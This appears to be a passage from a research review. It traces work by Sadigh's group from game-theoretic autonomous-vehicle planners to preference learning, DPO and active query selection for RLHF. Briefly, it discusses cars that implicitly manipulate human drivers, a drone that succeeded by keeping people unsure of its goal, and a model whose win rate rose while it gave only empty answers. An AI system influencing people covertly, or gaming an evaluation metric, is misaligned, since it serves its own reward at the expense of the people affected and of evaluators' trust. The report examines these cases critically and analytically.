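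Drivers may also learn to exploit a car that always gives way. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Cooper, Lee and colleagues at Brown University gave a virtual car a policy that punished drivers for bullying it and kept the car's own losses as small as possible. The policy discouraged bullying.

### Is this manipulation?

These planners can influence people who don't know that a machine is trying to change their behaviour. In *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018), Sadigh and her co-authors note that a car optimising its own reward can implicitly "manipulate" a human driver's actions.

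Sadigh defends self-driving cars' influence on other drivers by arguing that it can serve good ends. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes cars that guide people towards safer driving and reduce congestion. Human drivers also influence one another all the time, for instance by edging into a lane to ask for space.

*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which concerns personalised robots in general, argues that whether influence is manipulative depends on whose interests it serves. Evaluators therefore have to consider the person's own goals as well as the designer's. By this test, backing up to let someone cross first seems harmless. Blocking two lanes to force a driver into a third is harder to defend unless it prevents something worse.

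Nothing in the basic planner favours harmless influence. It uses the driver's reward function to predict what the driver will do, but it maximises only the car's reward. A designer could add a penalty for inconveniencing other people, but someone would still have to decide its size. *Responsible Personalisation* warns that the risk is greatest in long-term interactions, where influence can build up. The drone example is troubling because the drone succeeded partly by keeping people unsure of its goal.

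### Later planners and industry

Later researchers kept the leader-follower structure but relaxed some of its assumptions. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), which Sadigh also co-wrote, adds a second planner that looks further ahead using a simplified model of how the cars move. This planner lets the other driver respond anew at each step and can assign probabilities to several responses instead of assuming the other driver will choose the best one.

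The approach also appears in the wider literature on autonomous driving. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, presents the same calculation as the 2016 work in almost the same notation. It also describes planners for lane changes and two-car racing, some of which treat the drivers as equals rather than as leader and follower. The computation needed to solve one optimisation inside another remains a drawback.

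There is much less evidence of commercial use, and no deployed driving system can be shown to use the 2016 planner. In February 2026, the United States granted a patent on a method for near-accident driving developed by Cao, Bıyık, Sadigh and researchers at Toyota. The method first learns separate driving styles, such as timid and aggressive, by imitating demonstrations. It then uses reinforcement learning to decide when to switch between them, for example when another car suddenly pulls out. This method differs from the 2016 planner, and a patent doesn't show that any car uses it.

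## How much does human feedback training of language models owe to this work?

OpenAI and DeepMind, not Sadigh's group, developed the standard way of training language models on human feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues) appeared in June 2017, a month before Sadigh's paper on preference queries. Her group's links to language models came later, and most are modest.

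### Two papers a month apart

Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players, not language models. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip. A neural network learned a reward function from their choices through the softmax formula, while a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent to earn that reward. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, for which a reward function is hard to write by hand.

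Sadigh's system generated its queries from scratch and learned weights for five hand-picked features. Christiano's system used no hand-picked features and took its clips from the agent's current behavior. Both of Christiano's choices suit text, since nobody can list the features of a good answer in advance and a language model can easily produce new answers to compare.

Christiano and his co-authors said that they followed the same basic approach as papers by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, and that their way of collecting feedback closely followed Wilson and colleagues (2012). They didn't mention Sadigh. Their closest reference to her Berkeley circle was describing their method as an instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework Dragan had helped develop. The two 2017 papers both draw on statistics and earlier preference learning, but neither was based on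 the other.

Christiano's system also selected its queries, by training several reward networks on different samples of the answers and showing people the pairs on which the networks' predictions varied most. The team called this a crude approximation and reported that it made performance worse on some tasks. They wrote that they would ideally choose queries by the expected value of the information, an idea they credited to Akrour and others. Researchers in this line of work therefore had a reason to look for informative questions two years before Bıyık's paper on information gain.

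OpenAI researchers applied the method to text in 2019 and used it in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Liu, Shi and Sun's 2026 survey of later work, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists expected information gain among the common ways to choose comparisons, but its discussion of active learning cites neither Sadigh nor Bıyık.

### Training without a separate reward model

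One of Sadigh's students did work much closer to the methods that language-model developers use. In 2023 a different Stanford team introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without the reward model used in ordinary RLHF.

As Liu and colleagues explain, DPO starts from a penalty that RLHF normally includes to keep the model close to a reference model, usually the version from before this stage of training. With that penalty, the best possible model satisfies:

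reward of an answer = β log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Here π is the probability that the model gives to the answer, π_ref is the reference model's probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty. When the softmax formula compares two answers to the same prompt, the last term cancels. If people preferred A to B, that leaves:

DPO loss = −log σ(β log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − β log(π(B) / π_ref(B)))

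The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. Training lowers the loss by making A more likely relative to B than it was under the reference model.

Later in 2023, Joey Hejna, Sadigh and others published *Contrastive Preference Learning*, which does something similar for sequences of actions. Two of the DPO authors, Rafael Rafailov and Chelsea Finn, were on the team. The method assumes that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best ones available. A robot that is still far from its goal but moving the right way has low regret, even if it has earned no reward yet. Under standard assumptions, a good policy's own probabilities reveal how good each action is, so the method can score a clip without a reward model:

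score of a clip = sum over its steps of γᵗ α log π(action | state)

contrastive loss = −log σ(score(A) − score(B))

The policy learns to make the actions in the preferred clip more likely than those in the rejected one. The constant α sets the scale, and γ gives later steps slightly less weight. The paper presents DPO as a special case in which each clip is a single complete answer, both answers respond to the same prompt, and the score includes a reference model. Hejna and Sadigh's method generalised DPO but can't have inspired it, because DPO came out first. They ran their main experiments on simulated robot arms.

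Hejna then worked on language models directly. With Rafailov and others, he wrote *From r to Q\** (2024), which analyses DPO token by token, much as the robotics paper had treated one action at a time. Most of the *Contrastive Preference Learning* team, but not Sadigh, also studied how DPO and similar methods overoptimise.

Kwon's and Shih's jobs at Anthropic don't show what methods the company uses. Kwon's *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023), written with Sadigh, applied language models to reward design, rather than using reward learning to train language models. A language model judged whether an agent's behaviour matched what the user had described, and that judgment served as the reward. Shih's *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023), written with Sadigh and Ermon, is about sampling from generative models and doesn't involve preferences.

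### Questions that don't change behaviour

*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, the 2024 critique by Ellis, Ghosal, Bıyık and colleagues, argues that information gain wastes questions by trying to pin down every parameter of the reward function, even though many different parameter values produce the same behaviour. Information gain also gives equal priority to a weight that matters for only a few unusual trajectories and one that affects nearly all of them.

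Their alternative considers each answer the person might give. It takes pairs of reward functions that would still be plausible after that answer and measures how alike they are in practice:

score of a query = expected value of f(R, R′) after the answer

R and R′ are the two reward functions, and f is a similarity measure the designer chooses, such as whether both functions predict the same choices. The learner picks the question with the highest score. If two candidates differ in a weight but match on everything the designer cares about, the learner doesn't try to distinguish them. Ellis and colleagues showed that information gain is a special case of their rule.

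They tested the rule on text as well as robots. The learner queried 50 simulated people about comments on a Reddit forum for veterinary questions, then predicted their preferences on a philosophy forum. It described each comment by eleven features, including readability and sentiment, and learned how much weight each person gave them. The new rule led to better predictions on the philosophy forum than information gain did, and it also did better when a reward learned on one robot arm was used on another. The largest improvement across all the experiments was 85%.

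The text result is relevant to language models because people find some texts much easier to compare than others. But the experiment did not train a language model, and its simulated people answered according to the softmax formula. Ellis and colleagues left reward functions with very many parameters, such as deep neural networks, for later work.

They took the problem of hard comparisons from *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), whose many authors include Bıyık, Dragan and Sadigh. The paper groups RLHF's problems by whether they lie in the human feedback, the reward model or the policy trained on that model. Within each group, it separates problems that better RLHF might solve from fundamental ones that need other methods. One fundamental problem is that people can't reliably judge work on difficult tasks, and another is that a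 single reward function can't represent a diverse society. Better queries would reduce the number of labels needed but wouldn't solve either problem.

### Papers that cite the group

*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) cites Sadigh's 2017 paper and her 2018 paper with Bıyık in one sentence, as earlier examples of choosing comparisons actively. But its method draws on research into dueling bandits, which are algorithms that learn from pairwise choices.

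ActiveDPO uses the language model itself to choose which pairs of answers people should label. For each pair, it computes how each answer's reward would change with small changes to the model's parameters, then subtracts one answer's numbers from the other's. It favours pairs whose differences are least like those of pairs people have already labelled. In each round of the experiments, the model wrote three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the algorithm picked 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs for labelling.

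Lin and colleagues trained three models, with two to seven billion parameters, to summarise posts and answer questions. Their responses received higher rewards with ActiveDPO than with random selection or two earlier active methods, though in one test the rewards were nearly equal by the last round. A reward model trained on human preferences supplied the labels and scored the results, so the tests measured how well the language models learned to produce responses that this reward model scored highly.

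*Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) owes the group more. It cites four of the group's papers, including the one on information gain, and builds queries from scratch, as Sadigh did in 2017. Maegan Tucker, a co-author, had worked with Bıyık and Sadigh on the exoskeleton study, so the team isn't entirely independent of Sadigh's.

They keep information gain but change the model of how people answer, treating people as unreliable both when two options are nearly identical and when they are too different to compare easily. The algorithm centres each query on its current estimate of what the person likes, varies the options in the direction where that estimate is most uncertain, and searches for a moderate distance between them. If the person can only compare existing items, it looks for a real pair close to this ideal one.

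For text, they learned one Reddit user's preferences between summaries. Their method predicted the user's choices about as well as a search through every available pair, and picked each question much faster. A test on one person is little evidence of how well the method would work for others, and again they did not train a language model on the result.

### Does choosing the queries help a language model?

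Three papers from 2026 bear on this question, and none cites Sadigh or Bıyık. The most favourable result is in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used fewer than 20,000 labels to train a nine-billion-parameter model that matched the performance of ordinary RLHF with 200,000 labels.

Much of that gain came without choosing queries. In the ordinary, offline version, the original model wrote all the answers before training began. An online version updated the model after every 64 comparisons and collected new answers from the improved model. It also added a small positive nudge to the training signal, which stopped performance from collapsing partway through. This version picked its pairs at random and still did much better than offline training.

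The full method added active selection. For each prompt, the model generated sixteen answers, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model each predicted which answer in a pair would win. The algorithm selected for feedback the pair on which the predictions varied most. For a prompt about whether a comment was positive or negative, it selected "positive" and "Neutral" rather than "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

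The share due to query choice is therefore the difference between the online version and the full method. Asghari and colleagues plot both, and the full method does better, but they don't say how many labels it saves over the online version. The tenfold figure compares the full method with offline training.

Extrapolating from fitted curves, they also project a 1,000-fold gain, at which one million labels would be as effective as one billion. Their offline experiments stopped at 200,000 labels, so the projection extends that curve to 5,000 times that number. A larger reward model simulated all the human choices using the softmax formula.

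A month later, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported in *Random Is Hard to Beat* that active selection gave no consistent advantage over random selection. They trained four models of up to seven billion parameters with online DPO, on tasks covering harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. Reward models or GPT-5 models supplied the labels. Both selection methods had the same number of labels and could use new answers from the current model.

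Random selection had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge, although many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. It did better in all six combinations with a GPT-5 judge. In one example with the full GPT-5 as judge, the model trained with random selection beat its starting version 54.7% of the time, compared with 49.0% for active selection. Each round of selection and training took about 181 seconds with active selection and 9 with random selection.

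Active selection sometimes seemed to prevent a model from losing its general abilities. On the harmlessness task, with two of the judges, the smallest Gemma model lost about 10 to 12 percentage points on standard benchmarks with random selection and almost nothing with active selection. But on the instruction task, a Llama model lost 9 points with active selection and gained 1 with random selection.

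Win rates can mislead. One model ended up giving only empty answers, yet its win rate rose above 70%. Google DeepMind's result also calls for some caution, because the same simulator was used both to provide the labels and to pick the winners.

### Why the results differ

Oh and colleagues' random baseline already had the benefit of online training, so their result should be compared with the unquantified gap in Google DeepMind's experiment, not with the tenfold gain. It would be much less of a contradiction if query choice helped modestly in one set-up and not at all in another.

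The two teams also used different rules. Oh and colleagues first picked the prompts on which the model's answers were least predictable, then chose the pairs with the largest difference between the rewards the model assigned. A large difference often means that the model already ranks the two answers correctly, so the label adds little information. Lin and colleagues had given the same explanation for why an earlier method that used reward differences did worse than random selection on Llama-2.

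Google DeepMind's rule instead favors pairs of answers on which the networks disagree. Suppose half the networks give answer A a 90% chance of winning and the other half give it 10%. The variance of their predictions is 0.16, and the information gain is about 0.53 bits. If every network gives it 90%, both measures are zero, even though the difference in reward is large. Both are also zero for identical answers, so this rule avoids the flaw in volume removal. But its closest forerunner is the disagreement rule that Christiano and colleagues tried in 2017.

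Model size is a weaker explanation for the conflict. Lin and colleagues observed that selection methods tend to differ less on larger models, but Google DeepMind found a benefit on a larger model than any Oh and colleagues tested.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, give another reason to think that the rule matters. Many active methods for language models use standard objectives from experimental design, which reduce uncertainty about rewards wherever it is largest. Zhao and Jun object that a learner can be very unsure how much better one answer is and still be sure that it is better. They score each pair by:

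remaining uncertainty = margin of error − size of the estimated reward difference

If the estimated difference is 3 with a margin of error of 2, the score is −1 and the learner can move on. If the estimate is 0.05 with a margin of 0.25, the score is 0.2, so this pair is worth asking about despite its much smaller margin. In a simple case with 100 unrelated comparisons, 99 clear and one ten times closer, a standard objective needs on the order of 10,000 labels and theirs needs about 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

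On a public dataset of human preferences, Zhao and Jun's rule predicted held-out choices better than random selection and four other methods. The labels came from people, unlike those in the other two 2026 papers. However, they trained only a simple reward function on top of a frozen language model. When they used it to pick the best of eight answers, their rule again did best on average, but some differences were within the margin of error.

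Zhao and Jun's rule also conflicts with the information-gain rule that Bıyık and colleagues proposed in 2019. Zhao and Jun's favors pairs of nearly equal answers, which information gain ranks lower. When two answers differ in reward by 0.1, the softmax formula predicts that a person will choose the better one only 52.5% of the time. Determining which is better therefore takes many labels, and a language model that confuses the two performs only slightly worse. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves the language model trained on it.
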